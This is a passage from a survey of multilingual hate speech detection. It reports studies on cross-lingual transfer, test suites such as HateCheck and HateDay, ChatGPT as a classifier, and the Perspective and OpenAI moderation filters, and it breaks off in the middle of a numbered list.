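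Second, she added 1% of the training posts in the test language, which is about 25 Italian or 29 Spanish tweets. This raised the Italian score of a model trained on English and Spanish from 0.440 to 0.660, averaged over ten random selections. The Spanish score of a model trained on English and Italian rose from 0.603 to 0.702. The added tweets closed about 60% of the gap to the in-language model in Italian and 40% in Spanish.

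When trained on English and tested on Italian tweets about women, XLM-R, a stronger model than mBERT, scored 0.604 compared with mBERT's 0.449. XLM-R still did better when trained on Italian, scoring 0.806.

Most of these errors are over-flagging, so a platform that used such a classifier would delete harmless Italian swearing. This harm differs from leaving abuse online and from a chatbot answering a dangerous request. Under-flagging also occurred. In Pamungkas and Patti's experiment on the same Italian dataset, the classifier trained on translated tweets missed 87% of the misogyny. Transfer between the same two languages can therefore fail in either direction, depending on the method.

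mBERT had seen plenty of Italian and Spanish text in pretraining, so a lack of data probably did not cause the errors. It had not learned how people swear in those languages. Keyword sampling partly explains the size of the effect, because the organisers had searched for insults to women and so collected unusually many tweets with these phrases. In ordinary traffic the phrases would be rarer and the average score would fall less, but a person who used one would face the same error.

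### A rerun with datasets of equal size

Nozza's training sets ranged from 1,618 to 4,500 posts, which makes some of her comparisons uneven. The English data on immigrants was also flawed. A model trained on it scored only 0.368 on English test tweets because it had learned to treat hashtags such as #SendThemBack as proof of hate. Stappen and colleagues had already found this mismatch between the training and test tweets. Among English tweets that mentioned building "the wall" or "that wall", 97% were hateful in the training set but only 35% in the test set.

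Montariol, Riabi and Seddah (2022), in *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training*, repeated the experiments under stricter conditions. They cut every dataset to 2,591 posts, merged the old training and test posts, split them again at random and averaged the results of five runs. They also tried XLM-T, a version of XLM-R with extra pretraining on about 200 million unlabelled tweets. Each cell gives the macro-F1 of the model trained in English, then that of the model trained in the test language.

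| Hate against, and test language | Nozza, mBERT | Montariol and colleagues, mBERT | Montariol and colleagues, XLM-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, Italian | 0.449 / 0.808 | 0.434 / 0.883 | 0.606 / 0.903 |
| Women, Spanish | 0.546 / 0.839 | 0.417 / 0.769 | 0.615 / 0.803 |
| Immigrants, Italian | 0.590 / 0.777 | 0.638 / 0.763 | 0.735 / 0.784 |
| Immigrants, Spanish | 0.633 / 0.630 | 0.485 / 0.809 | 0.485 / 0.842 |

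After the new split, transfer still failed on posts about women, and the failure in Italian grew larger. The apparent success on Spanish posts about immigrants disappeared. There, the Spanish-trained model improved by 18 points with no more training posts than before, while the English-trained model, now with about a third as many posts, got worse. Exclamations built on insults to women are unlikely to make a model misjudge posts about immigrants, so something else must also obstruct transfer. Nozza's contrast between the two targets is therefore less clear than it first appeared, but her explanation for the Italian errors still stands.

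Pretraining on tweets, which required no hate speech labels, improved results in three of the four rows. In Italian, it brought detection of hate against immigrants to within five points of the in-language model. However, the in-language models were pretrained on the same tweets and still scored higher.

Montariol and colleagues then tried to supply the missing knowledge of a language through other tasks. A language with no labelled hateful posts may still have reviews labelled as positive or negative, or texts with the names of people and places labelled. The team trained XLM-R on such auxiliary tasks in all three languages and, at the same time, on hate speech in one language, then tested it on hate speech in another. The table shows the average change in points over the six transfer pairs.

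| Added training task | Immigrants | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising positive and negative tweets | +1.4 | −3.9 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | +1.5 | −2.5 |
| Both of these | +2.5 | −4.7 |
| Grammatical analysis | −3.8 | −7.8 |

The best combination gained 2.5 points on hate speech against immigrants, where the average gap to the in-language model was 17.5 points, but did worse on hate speech against women. Learning to recognize whether a tweet is positive does not teach a model that a particular insult is also used as a harmless curse, and may even make the model more likely to take the insult literally.

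They also tested their models on *HateCheck* and its multilingual version, whose hand-written cases each test one ability. Transfer lowered scores most on cases with slurs, by 15 points for immigrants and 17 for women. On cases with profanity, the transferred models scored 18 points higher for women than models trained in the test language. This suggests that the difficulty comes from particular words, whose force a model can only learn from people who use them, rather than from swearing in general.

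### How many labelled posts a language needs

In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) tested how many posts a team should label in a new language. They trained 3,000 models in Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Italian, giving each between 10 and 2,000 labelled posts in the test language and drawing ten random samples of each size. Some models were pretrained on a single language and fine-tuned only on these posts. Others used the multilingual model XLM-T and were first trained on 20,000 English posts from one of three datasets. The table compares the single-language models with the XLM-T models first trained on the English dataset that worked best in four of the five languages.

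| Test language | 20 posts: native only | 20 posts: English first | 200 posts: native only | 200 posts: English first | 2,000 posts: native only | 2,000 posts: English first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Portuguese | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Hindi | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Arabic | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
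| Italian | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

With 20 labelled posts in the target language, training on English first adds between 8 and 26 points. Most of that advantage is gone by 200 posts, and by 2,000 the models trained only on the target language do as well or better. English data can therefore replace a few hundred labels in the target language, but not a full dataset.

The gains also shrink as the data grow. Röttger and colleagues fitted the scores to the formula

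F = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> ln(N)

where F is macro-F1 and N is the number of native posts. In this formula every doubling of N adds the same amount, β<sub>1</sub> ln(2). For the single-language Spanish model, β<sub>1</sub> is 0.079, so each doubling adds about 5.5 points. Going from 20 posts to 40 requires 20 new labels, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 requires 1,000 new labels for the same gain. The formula accounts for 92% of the variation in the Spanish scores and between 69% and 78% in the other four languages. Their advice is to label a small set first, measure the gain, and only then decide whether to label more.

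These scores come from test posts that resemble the training posts. On Multilingual HateCheck, whose cases none of the models had seen, extra native data made some models worse. The best Arabic model scored 0.60 after training on 20 native posts but 0.31 after 2,000, by which point it was closer to classifying everything as harmless. The researchers attribute this to the narrow range of the Arabic posts, which came from searches about conflict between Islamic sects. The Hindi data, collected through hashtags on Covid and Indian politics, had a similar effect. A few hundred native posts are enough only if they cover a variety of targets and topics.

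### Translation compared with a little native data

The three main remedies are to translate the training posts into the test language, to translate incoming posts into the training language, and to label a few posts originally written in the test language. Nobody has tested all three on the same data, and the studies use different versions of F1, so figures in this table are comparable only within a row.

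| Remedy | Trained on → tested on | Before | After | In-language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated training posts (Pamungkas and Patti) | English → Italian, women | – | 0.150 | 0.854 |
| Posts in both languages plus a word list (Pamungkas and Patti) | English → Italian, women | – | 0.497 | 0.854 |
| Translated test posts (Stappen and colleagues) | English → Spanish | 0.534 | 0.644 | 0.697 |
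| Translated test posts (Stappen and colleagues) | Spanish → English | 0.532 | 0.650 | 0.712 |
| 1% native posts (Nozza) | English and Spanish → Italian, women | 0.440 | 0.660 | 0.808 |
| 1% native posts (Nozza) | English and Italian → Spanish, women | 0.603 | 0.702 | 0.839 |

Translating the training posts seems the weakest of the three approaches, although the systems that used it were older and lacked multilingual pretraining like mBERT's. In one study, translating the incoming posts closed about two thirds of the gap between English and Spanish, while adding 1% of native posts gained less than half as much.

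Translating incoming posts requires a good translation system, which many low-resource languages lack. Translation can also fail on the words that matter most, since a literal translation of *porca puttana* would reproduce the error that Nozza found. Stappen and colleagues did not separate their results by target, so their average gain may hide a poor result on women.

Translation can also help when labelled posts exist in the target language. Aluru and colleagues translated labelled posts from each language into English and trained an English-only model on the translations. The model scored 0.766 in German, against 0.652 for mBERT trained on the original posts. It also scored higher than mBERT in Polish and French, but lower in Italian, Spanish and Indonesian.

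To avoid both translation and new manual labels, Bigoulaeva and colleagues trained several models on English posts, labelled German text by a vote among the models' predictions, and then trained the models further on those labels. Most of the models improved. But a mistake that all the models share would also win the vote, so the method seems poorly suited to errors like the Italian one.

Of the three, a small set of native posts has the best evidence. It helped in every study that tried it, and it is the only one that directly shows a model how local speakers use a word. But it requires annotators who speak the language, whom zero-shot transfer was supposed to make unnecessary.

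### Fourteen languages in 2026

Most of the early studies used European languages and trained on English. In 2026, Bokaei and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, as a hate speech classifier for each of 14 languages and tested each copy in all 14. Of the 196 train-test pairs, 182 were cross-lingual. They capped the training data at about 9,000 posts per language, about half of them hateful, so that English would not have the advantage of more data. They averaged five runs and repeated the main experiments with two of Google's Gemma models, which produced the same groups of languages.

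Training and testing in the same language usually gave the best result, with macro-F1 between 0.75 and 0.96. The English-trained model scored 0.78 on French, 0.74 on Spanish and 0.69 on German, 16 to 21 points below the models trained in those languages. Some of the best transfer was between languages other than English. The Urdu-trained model scored 0.85 on Hindi, as high as the Hindi-trained one, and the Indonesian-trained model scored 0.79 on Persian, one point below the Persian-trained one. By contrast, the Chinese-trained model scored only 0.38 on Arabic.

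Bokaei and colleagues then used Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, to look for properties of a language pair that go with good transfer. Linguistic similarity, calculated from databases of grammatical and other structural features, correlated most strongly with the scores, at 0.46. The correlation was 0.35 for the overlap between the years in which the two datasets were collected, and −0.19 for the difference in dataset size.

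A correlation of 0.46 is moderate. Linguistic similarity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the rankings (0.46² ≈ 0.21). The study's very small p-values overstate how certain the link is, because the 182 pairs reuse the same 14 datasets and so are not independent observations. One unusually clear or messy dataset affects 26 pairs.

The study also tested whether a single model trained on all the data would do better. The table gives macro-F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for in-language training and three ways of combining languages.

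| Language | Training posts | In-language | All 14, full datasets | All 14, equal shares | Group of languages that transfer well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Spanish | 9,000 | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| German | 9,008 | 90 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| French | 7,483 | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Turkish | 9,010 | 90 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Urdu | 9,000 | 85 | 88 | 87 | 90 |
| Indonesian | 9,005 | 82 | 84 | 83 | 85 |
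| Arabic | 9,005 | 91 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| Bengali | 9,007 | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Chinese | 4,950 | 75 | 72 | 76 | 78 |
| Hindi | 4,171 | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Malay | 3,403 | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |
| Korean | 3,065 | 75 | 71 | 73 | 75 |
| Persian | 2,060 | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |

Pooling all the data raised scores for the four European languages but lowered them by 3 to 16 points for all five languages with fewer than 5,000 training posts. Dataset size doesn't fully explain the losses, because Bengali lost 13 points with as many posts as English. Giving each language an equal share of the training data cut Hindi's loss from 12 points to 4, but Malay still lost 15 and Persian 13. A company that trains one model on all its labelled posts could therefore raise its average score while making the classifier worse for speakers of languages with less training data.

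Training on a smaller group of languages worked better. Bokaei and colleagues identified five groups of languages that transferred well to one another, such as Urdu, Hindi and Bengali, or Indonesian and Malay. Training on a group raised scores for 12 of the 14 languages, by about three points on average, and lowered none. But they had chosen the groups using the same transfer scores, so this partly confirms a pattern they already knew about. To check, they left one language at a time out of the three largest groups, and each omitted language still benefited from training on the rest of its group.

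Some pairs do not fit the linguistic explanation. Transfer was good between Indonesian and Persian and between Arabic and Urdu, although the languages in each pair belong to unrelated families. Bokaei and colleagues suggest that shared culture may explain these cases, meaning similar religious and political quarrels, insults and ways of shaming people. They got the idea from reading posts that a model classified correctly only after training on another language. For instance, Indonesian and Malay posts both use "dog" and "devil" as slurs and judge people by their religious observance.

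Those readings also suggest that blatant hate is the easiest kind to detect across languages. The Persian-trained model flagged a French post that wished death on a "filthy race". The Spanish-trained model flagged crude Chinese insults against feminists but missed a post that attacked women through a story about a Tang dynasty emperor. The Korean-trained model did better on such indirect posts. Missing them is under-flagging, the opposite of the error in Nozza's Italian tweets.

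Bokaei and colleagues presented the cultural explanation as a hypothesis and did not measure cultural similarity. The datasets also differ in topic, labelling rules and annotators, and any of these differences could produce the same groups. For example, the Urdu data contain many explicit slurs, which may make Urdu a good language to train on for reasons unrelated to shared culture. Testing the hypothesis would require datasets from pairs of languages that are equally similar in structure but differ in how much culture their speakers share.

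## Hand-written test suites and tests on representative posts

Researchers usually test a classifier on posts held out from the same collection as its training data. A classifier can therefore score well even if it has only learned the keywords used to collect the posts. The score is also an average, so it doesn't show which kinds of post the classifier gets wrong. To address these problems, some researchers wrote their own test posts aimed at particular weaknesses, and others labelled a random sample of real posts.

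### How a functional test works

*HateCheck* uses functional testing, a software engineering method in which testers check a program's output for chosen inputs without looking at its inner workings. The English suite has 29 functional tests, of which 18 use hateful posts and 11 use harmless posts that resemble them. Röttger and colleagues say they based the tests on a review of earlier research and 21 interviews with staff at British, American and German organisations that deal with online hate.

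The harmless posts matter most because they expose classifiers that rely on keywords. For example, "I hate [group]" is hateful when the gap is filled with the name of a protected group, but "Nobody should say 'I hate [group]'" is harmless. A classifier that looks only for "hate" near the name of a group will flag both. This would barely lower its score on held-out data with few replies of the second kind. A functional test makes the fault obvious, because the classifier gets every case of the first kind right and every case of the second kind wrong. Röttger later used similar contrasts in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that chatbots may wrongly refuse.

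The English classifiers tested on *HateCheck*, two of them commercial products, relied too heavily on particular words. They also detected hate against some groups less well than the same hate against others.

### Multilingual HateCheck

In 2022 Röttger and colleagues extended the suite to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. For each language, a native speaker with experience of hate speech research or labelling adapted the English cases, changing idioms, slurs and swear words where a literal translation would sound wrong. Most cases come from templates with a gap for a slur or the name of a group. The cases in each language cover seven protected groups chosen for that language. The Hindi groups include lower-caste people and people from north-east India, and the Spanish and Portuguese groups include Indigenous people.

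The result was 36,582 cases in 34 functional tests, and about 70% of the cases are hateful. Each language has 25 to 27 of these tests, because some apply to only one writing system. For example, one Arabic test uses the Latin spelling that people type in chats, and one Mandarin test replaces characters with others that sound the same.

Three native speakers checked every case. At least two of the three disagreed with the writer's label for 0.7% of the Italian cases but 21% of the French ones. Röttger and colleagues kept the disputed cases because the language experts judged that nearly all the disagreements came from annotators who had not followed the written definition, for instance by labelling abuse of a profession as hate speech. That explanation is plausible, but the French scores are still less reliable than the Italian ones.

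The team then tested XLM-T, a version of XLM-R with extra pretraining on tweets. They fine-tuned it on labelled tweets in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, so the tests in the other seven languages were zero-shot. The model reached a macro-F1 of 0.847 in Spanish, 0.763 in Italian and 0.733 in Portuguese on held-out tweets, better than the results in the papers that introduced the datasets. It scored lower on Multilingual HateCheck in all three languages.

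| Language | Labelled training data | F1, hateful | F1, not hateful | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | No | 0.818 | 0.611 | 0.715 |
| Italian | Yes | 0.815 | 0.578 | 0.696 |
| Spanish | Yes | 0.799 | 0.591 | 0.695 |
| German | No | 0.826 | 0.552 | 0.689 |
| Portuguese | Yes | 0.835 | 0.534 | 0.685 |
| French | No | 0.826 | 0.526 | 0.676 |
| Dutch | No | 0.801 | 0.533 | 0.667 |
| Polish | No | 0.761 | 0.564 | 0.662 |
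| Arabic | No | 0.791 | 0.398 | 0.594 |
| Hindi (Latin script) | No | 0.785 | 0.377 | 0.581 |

The F1 scores for hateful posts are less impressive than they look, because 70% of the cases are hateful and a program that flagged everything would score about 0.82. Accuracy on individual tests shows that the model's performance differed between languages mainly on harmless posts.

| Test | Correct label | Arabic | Hindi | Italian | Mandarin | Polish |
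|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike of a group | Hateful | 82.9% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 76.4% | 67.9% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 76.9% | 64.4% | 52.1% | 70.7% | 51.1% |
| Hate expressed indirectly | Hateful | 75.2% | 85.0% | 62.1% | 52.1% | 55.7% |
| A hateful statement negated ("I don't hate …") | Harmless | 17.9% | 10.0% | 33.6% | 43.6% | 35.0% |
| Praise of a protected group | Harmless | 47.6% | 40.0% | 81.4% | 75.7% | 73.8% |
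| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Harmless | 10.3% | 17.1% | 37.9% | 43.9% | 61.4% |

In Arabic, the model flagged 83% of the posts that expressed strong dislike of a group and 90% of those that quoted hate to condemn it, so it had evidently not learned to tell them apart. In Polish, it flagged 68% and 39% respectively, so it distinguished them to some extent.

The model flagged too many posts as hateful in Hindi and Arabic, including some that praised a minority. It missed nearly half the posts with slurs in Polish and 57% of them in Spanish, although it had been trained on Spanish tweets and scored 0.847 on held-out ones. A platform that used one threshold for all ten languages would remove many harmless posts in Hindi and Arabic and leave much Spanish and Polish abuse online.

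The weakest results were for Hindi and Arabic, which are among the most widely spoken languages in the world. The training languages were all Romance, and Röttger and colleagues suggest that transfer works better between related languages. Mandarin doesn't fit this explanation, but they point out that XLM-R was pretrained on more text in Mandarin than in Arabic or Hindi. The Latin script may also have lowered the Hindi score, as it did in the earlier tests of mBERT on mixed Hindi and English. The suite cannot separate these causes. Its cases are also not literal translations of one another, so a difference of one or two points between languages means little.

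Templates also allow comparison between groups, because the sentences are identical except for the group named. In French, the model's macro-F1 was 0.709 on cases about women and 0.564 on the same cases about gay people. Its score was lowest on cases about disabled people in Italian and about black people in Mandarin.

### Hindi in two scripts

Multilingual HateCheck contains Hindi only in Latin letters, but many people write it in its own script, Devanagari, or switch between Hindi and English within a post. *HateCheckHIn* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2022) covers more of these ways of writing Hindi with 5,884 cases. Of these, 4,754 adapt 28 of the English functional tests to Hindi in Devanagari. The other 1,130, all hateful, belong to six new tests that mix languages or scripts. The ten target groups include Muslims, Hindus, Dalits, Pakistanis and Bangladeshis.

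The researchers tested Perspective's toxicity score and two copies of mBERT, each fine-tuned on the Hindi data from a different 2021 competition. The table shows the share of cases that each of the three classified correctly.

| Cases | mBERT, HASOC data | mBERT, CONSTRAINT data | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, Devanagari | 69% | 53% | 70% |
| Harmless, Devanagari | 33% | 62% | 77% |
| Hateful, Hindi in Latin letters | 0% | 59% | 25% |
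| Hateful, English in Devanagari letters | 13% | 1% | 24% |
| Hateful, all six mixed tests | 14% | 45% | 30% |

The model trained on HASOC data missed all 310 hateful posts written in Latin letters. XLM-T caught most of the hateful posts in Latin-script Hindi but also flagged most of the harmless ones. The two multilingual models made opposite errors on the same language and script, so the direction of the error depends on the model and its training data as much as on the language.

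The mixed tests contain no harmless posts, so a program that flagged everything would score 100% on them. They measure how easily a writer can evade a classifier by switching script, but not how often the classifier would flag ordinary mixed-language conversation.

### ChatGPT as a classifier

In 2023 the same research group tested whether a large language model would do better without any hate speech training data. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023) gave gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, a definition of hate speech and each case from *HateCheck* and Multilingual HateCheck, and asked it to answer only yes or no.

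| Language | Hateful cases | Harmless cases | Average of the two | Hate quoted in order to condemn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.7% | 78.6% | 89.2% | 41.0% |
| Portuguese | 98.5% | 75.8% | 87.1% | 28.0% |
| Dutch | 98.9% | 71.4% | 85.1% | 29.4% |
| Spanish | 99.2% | 69.3% | 84.2% | 31.1% |
| Italian | 98.2% | 69.2% | 83.7% | 20.5% |
| German | 99.5% | 67.8% | 83.6% | 20.6% |
| Mandarin | 97.7% | 67.7% | 82.7% | 26.2% |
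| French | 99.0% | 65.4% | 82.2% | 17.4% |
| Polish | 95.7% | 67.2% | 81.5% | 24.4% |
| Arabic | 93.3% | 49.9% | 71.6% | 1.4% |
| Hindi | 96.3% | 38.3% | 67.3% | 8.2% |

The paper presents the first two columns as F1 scores and the third as macro-F1, but the figures match the shares of hateful and harmless cases that ChatGPT labelled correctly. F1 for hateful posts drops when a classifier flags harmless ones, so it could not reach 0.96 in Hindi, where ChatGPT flagged most of the harmless cases. Converted to actual macro-F1, the results are roughly 0.69 for Hindi, 0.74 for Arabic and 0.89 for Portuguese. These are still well above XLM-T's 0.58, 0.59 and 0.69, and Hindi and Arabic still have the lowest scores.

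ChatGPT missed very little hate in any language, and nearly all its errors were over-flagging. In most languages it handled negation far better than XLM-T. It got every negated statement right in Portuguese, compared with 19% for XLM-T, but only 41% in Arabic and 34% in Hindi. On posts that quote hate to condemn it, it did worse than XLM-T in all ten languages except Portuguese. Outside English, it also often failed to distinguish protected groups from others. For example, it correctly classified abuse of a profession as not hate speech 76% of the time in English, but only 35% in Hindi and 46% in German.

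The model gave no label for 3.5% of the Arabic cases, 1.9% of the Hindi cases, and 20% of the Arabic posts in Latin chat spelling. Das and colleagues report that some replies described the model as an English one that could not judge text in other languages.

More recent models score higher on similar tests but still struggle with replies that condemn hate. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) is a test suite for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models drafted the translations, and native speakers chose or corrected them. Local experts drew on each country's laws to choose the protected groups, which added people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam. OpenAI's o3 had F1 scores from 0.80 in Thai to 0.89 in Indonesian, while Pangea, an open model whose multilingual training left out Tagalog, scored 0.54 in that language. Fine-tuning on local posts raised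 Pangea's Tagalog score by 14 points but lowered the Mandarin score of Google's Gemma by 12, perhaps because the added posts lacked the disguised spellings in the Mandarin tests. Before fine-tuning, the models did worst on replies that condemn hate.

### A random day on Twitter

Functional tests show which posts a classifier gets wrong, but not how many such posts people write. To estimate this, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, used a record of all tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, roughly 375 million. Excluding retweets, they drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three trained annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 93% of them.

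On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets that were not hateful were more common, by a factor of 2.5 in French and 19 in Portuguese.

The team measured classifiers by average precision. To calculate it, researchers rank all posts by the classifier's score and average the precision over every level of recall, from the highest-ranked posts to the whole list. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores roughly the share of posts that are hateful. Across the models tested, average precision was 87.2% on *HateCheck* and its multilingual version, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

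Part of this drop arises because the three figures have different baselines. A random ranking would get about 70% on the test suites but less than 1% on the tweets. The classifiers did far better than chance on the tweets, but even the best available models ranked many harmless tweets above hateful ones. This matters because platforms also have to find rare hate among mostly harmless posts.

| Language | Test suite | Random tweets (95% interval) |
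|---|---|---|
| French | 96.9% | 37.7% (± 6.0) |
| Spanish | 96.0% | 34.1% (± 6.2) |
| German | 97.2% | 19.3% (± 5.0) |
| Portuguese | 94.6% | 14.5% (± 6.9) |
| Indonesian | – | 11.1% (± 5.9) |
| Arabic | 89.6% | 10.2% (± 5.6) |
| English | 95.1% | 10.1% (± 3.5) |
| Turkish | – | 6.5% (± 3.8) |

These results are for the best model in each language, which was Perspective in every case except German. Tonneau and colleagues contrast the average of 23.1% for the five European languages with 9.3% for the other three. French and Spanish account for much of that gap, since English did no better than Arabic or Indonesian. Hateful tweets were also rarer in English (0.4%), which by itself lowers average precision. In the country samples, the best model scored 42.9% on tweets from India, 30.9% on those from Nigeria, 12.3% on those from the United States and 9.1% on those from Kenya. The best model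 for Nigeria was trained on Nigerian tweets, while Perspective scored 8.6% there.

Offensive tweets caused many of the false alarms, making up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best model ranked highest in each sample. Many of the neutral tweets with high scores merely mentioned hate speech, such as one asking which political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman. The difficulty with quoted hate seen in the hand-written tests therefore affects ordinary posts too.

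A difference in definitions explains some of the missed hate. *HateDay* counts attacks on people for their politics as hate speech, so its annotators labelled a tweet calling Germany's Greens vermin as hateful, which *HateCheck*'s definition would exclude. Political attacks like this account for up to 66% of the hate in the German sample. Political hate was over-represented among the missed tweets in 10 of the 12 samples, and few academic datasets cover it. Performance was better where academic datasets covered the groups that people attacked (a correlation of 0.76), but it was not significantly related to the number of labelled posts. With only 12 samples, this is suggestive at most. If it holds, labelling more posts about the usual targets would help less than labelling posts about neglected ones.

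Two small language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, generally did worse than the best of the trained classifiers. The test put them at a disadvantage because it scored each tweet by the share of three runs in which the model answered "hateful". This allowed only four possible scores, too few to rank the tweets most likely to be hateful finely. But *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, by Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, also found that prompted models did worse than fine-tuned classifiers in eight languages other than English.

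### What this means for automatic moderation

No threshold gave any of the best models both precision and recall above 50%. A platform that let one of them delete tweets unaided would remove mostly harmless posts or miss most of the hate, and perhaps both. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that public models are unsuitable for automatic removal and calculate what human review would cost instead:

S = recall × share of hateful posts / precision

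S is the share of all tweets that the model flags for human review. To catch more than 80% of the hate, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, which in English means 5.1 million a day. With 0.7% of tweets hateful, a recall of 0.8 and an S of 10% imply a precision of about 0.06, so moderators would read about 17 harmless tweets for every hateful one. If they reviewed only 1% of tweets, they would catch between 20% and 40% of the hate in most samples. In Turkish, even reviewing 10% would catch only about 40%.

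Platforms may do better than this because they have private models, user reports and account histories, none of which the study could use. They also care more about how many people see hateful posts than how many exist. The results are strong evidence about the tools available to researchers and small websites, but only indirect evidence about Facebook or YouTube.

### What each method misses

Passing a functional test is weak evidence that a classifier works. Perspective scored 95.1% on the English suite and 10.1% on random English tweets. The hand-written cases are short, stand alone and have a clear right answer, whereas real replies often depend on the post above them. Annotators had also disagreed more often about the hateful tweets that classifiers missed in *HateDay* than about the other hateful tweets. Developers can also tune a model to the suite. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de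 Araujo and Roth (2022) trained classifiers on *HateCheck* cases and found that the classifiers then performed worse on ordinary hate speech data.

Failing such a test is more informative. If a model flags 90% of the Arabic posts that condemn hate, users who write such posts will run into this fault, however rare those posts are. A random sample would probably not expose it. The 20,000 tweets from Kenya contained 31 hateful ones and those from India 430, too few to measure how well a classifier detects hate against one small group or in one form. Random samples are also expensive to label, since annotators have to read well over a hundred harmless tweets for each hateful one.

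*HateDay* covers text from one platform on one day, in languages that already had hate speech datasets. Multilingual HateCheck covers no African language except Arabic. Both leave out hundreds of languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Zulu.

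## Toxicity filters in service and toxic text produced by models

Well before 2023, language model developers were using classifiers for abusive text to remove abuse from training text, check user messages and model replies, and measure how often models produced abuse. In any of these roles, a classifier that works badly in one language leaves that language less protected. The two best-documented services are Jigsaw's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation classifier.

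### Perspective API and the 2020 competition

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017. It scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In 61 of them, researchers used it to evaluate language models, and in 29 they used it to filter training text.

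In 2020 Jigsaw held a public competition on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. Entrants received labelled comments only in English and had to score comments in French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. The test comments came from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. According to TensorFlow's description of the data, a comment counted as toxic if most annotators called it toxic.

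This was cross-lingual transfer at a larger scale than in the academic experiments. It was not strictly zero-shot, because many entrants translated the English comments and trained on the translations, as Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) report in *A New Generation of Perspective API*. The competition ranked entries by AUC-ROC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The winner reached 0.954 by combining several large multilingual models with models for single languages. The version of Perspective that Jigsaw was about to replace scored 0.877 on the five languages other than Turkish, which it did not support.

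### The multilingual model of 2022

Until then, Jigsaw had trained separate models for individual languages. The new system was a single model that read the raw bytes of a text instead of looking up pieces of words in a fixed vocabulary, which helped it better handle misspellings and mixed languages. Jigsaw pretrained it on web pages and about 4.6 billion comments, then fine-tuned it on 38 million labelled records, most of them English. The table compares it with Jigsaw's own version of mBERT, which was also pretrained on the comments.

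| Language | Jigsaw's mBERT, AUC-ROC | New model, AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.982 | 0.977 |
| Chinese | 0.925 | 0.974 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.832 | 0.968 |
| Dutch | 0.842 | 0.947 |
| Czech | 0.881 | 0.934 |
| Korean | 0.855 | 0.916 |
| Arabic | 0.762 | 0.908 |
| Russian | 0.803 | 0.907 |
| Japanese | 0.649 | 0.896 |
| Polish | 0.853 | 0.896 |
| Portuguese | 0.878 | 0.888 |
| Indonesian | 0.812 | 0.819 |

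The new model scored slightly lower in English and higher in every other language tested, with the largest gains in Japanese and Arabic. On comments that mixed two or more languages, it scored 0.902, compared with 0.716 for the old Perspective.

These figures probably overstate the system's performance. Jigsaw drew the data from comments sent to Perspective and translated comments into several languages before people labelled them. Translated insults may not be ones that local speakers use, and local usage caused Nozza's Italian classifiers to fail. AUC-ROC also doesn't account for how rare toxic comments are, so these scores are compatible with the low average precision that Tonneau and colleagues measured for Perspective on random tweets.

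Lees and colleagues also tested the model on sentences that native speakers had written using the names of social groups. For the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", the model did no better than chance at scoring harmless sentences containing the word as less toxic than toxic sentences without it. A gay person writing in Korean about their life would therefore face a high risk of having harmless text flagged as toxic.

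Jigsaw began using the model in Perspective in December 2021 for Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, and Hindi in both scripts. Perspective already covered English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, and Spanish, and the total later reached 18. It never covered Turkish, Bengali, Urdu, or any language native to sub-Saharan Africa.

### OpenAI's moderation classifier

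In August 2022, OpenAI described its own filter in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced the final layer of a small GPT model with eight outputs. Five score sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and the other three cover severe forms, such as hateful threats.

The main difficulty was finding examples. In a random sample of the text passing through OpenAI's service, only 0.17% was hateful. The team therefore let the current classifier help choose what people would label next:

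1. Draw a large random sample of real traffic, mask personal details and score it with the current classifier.
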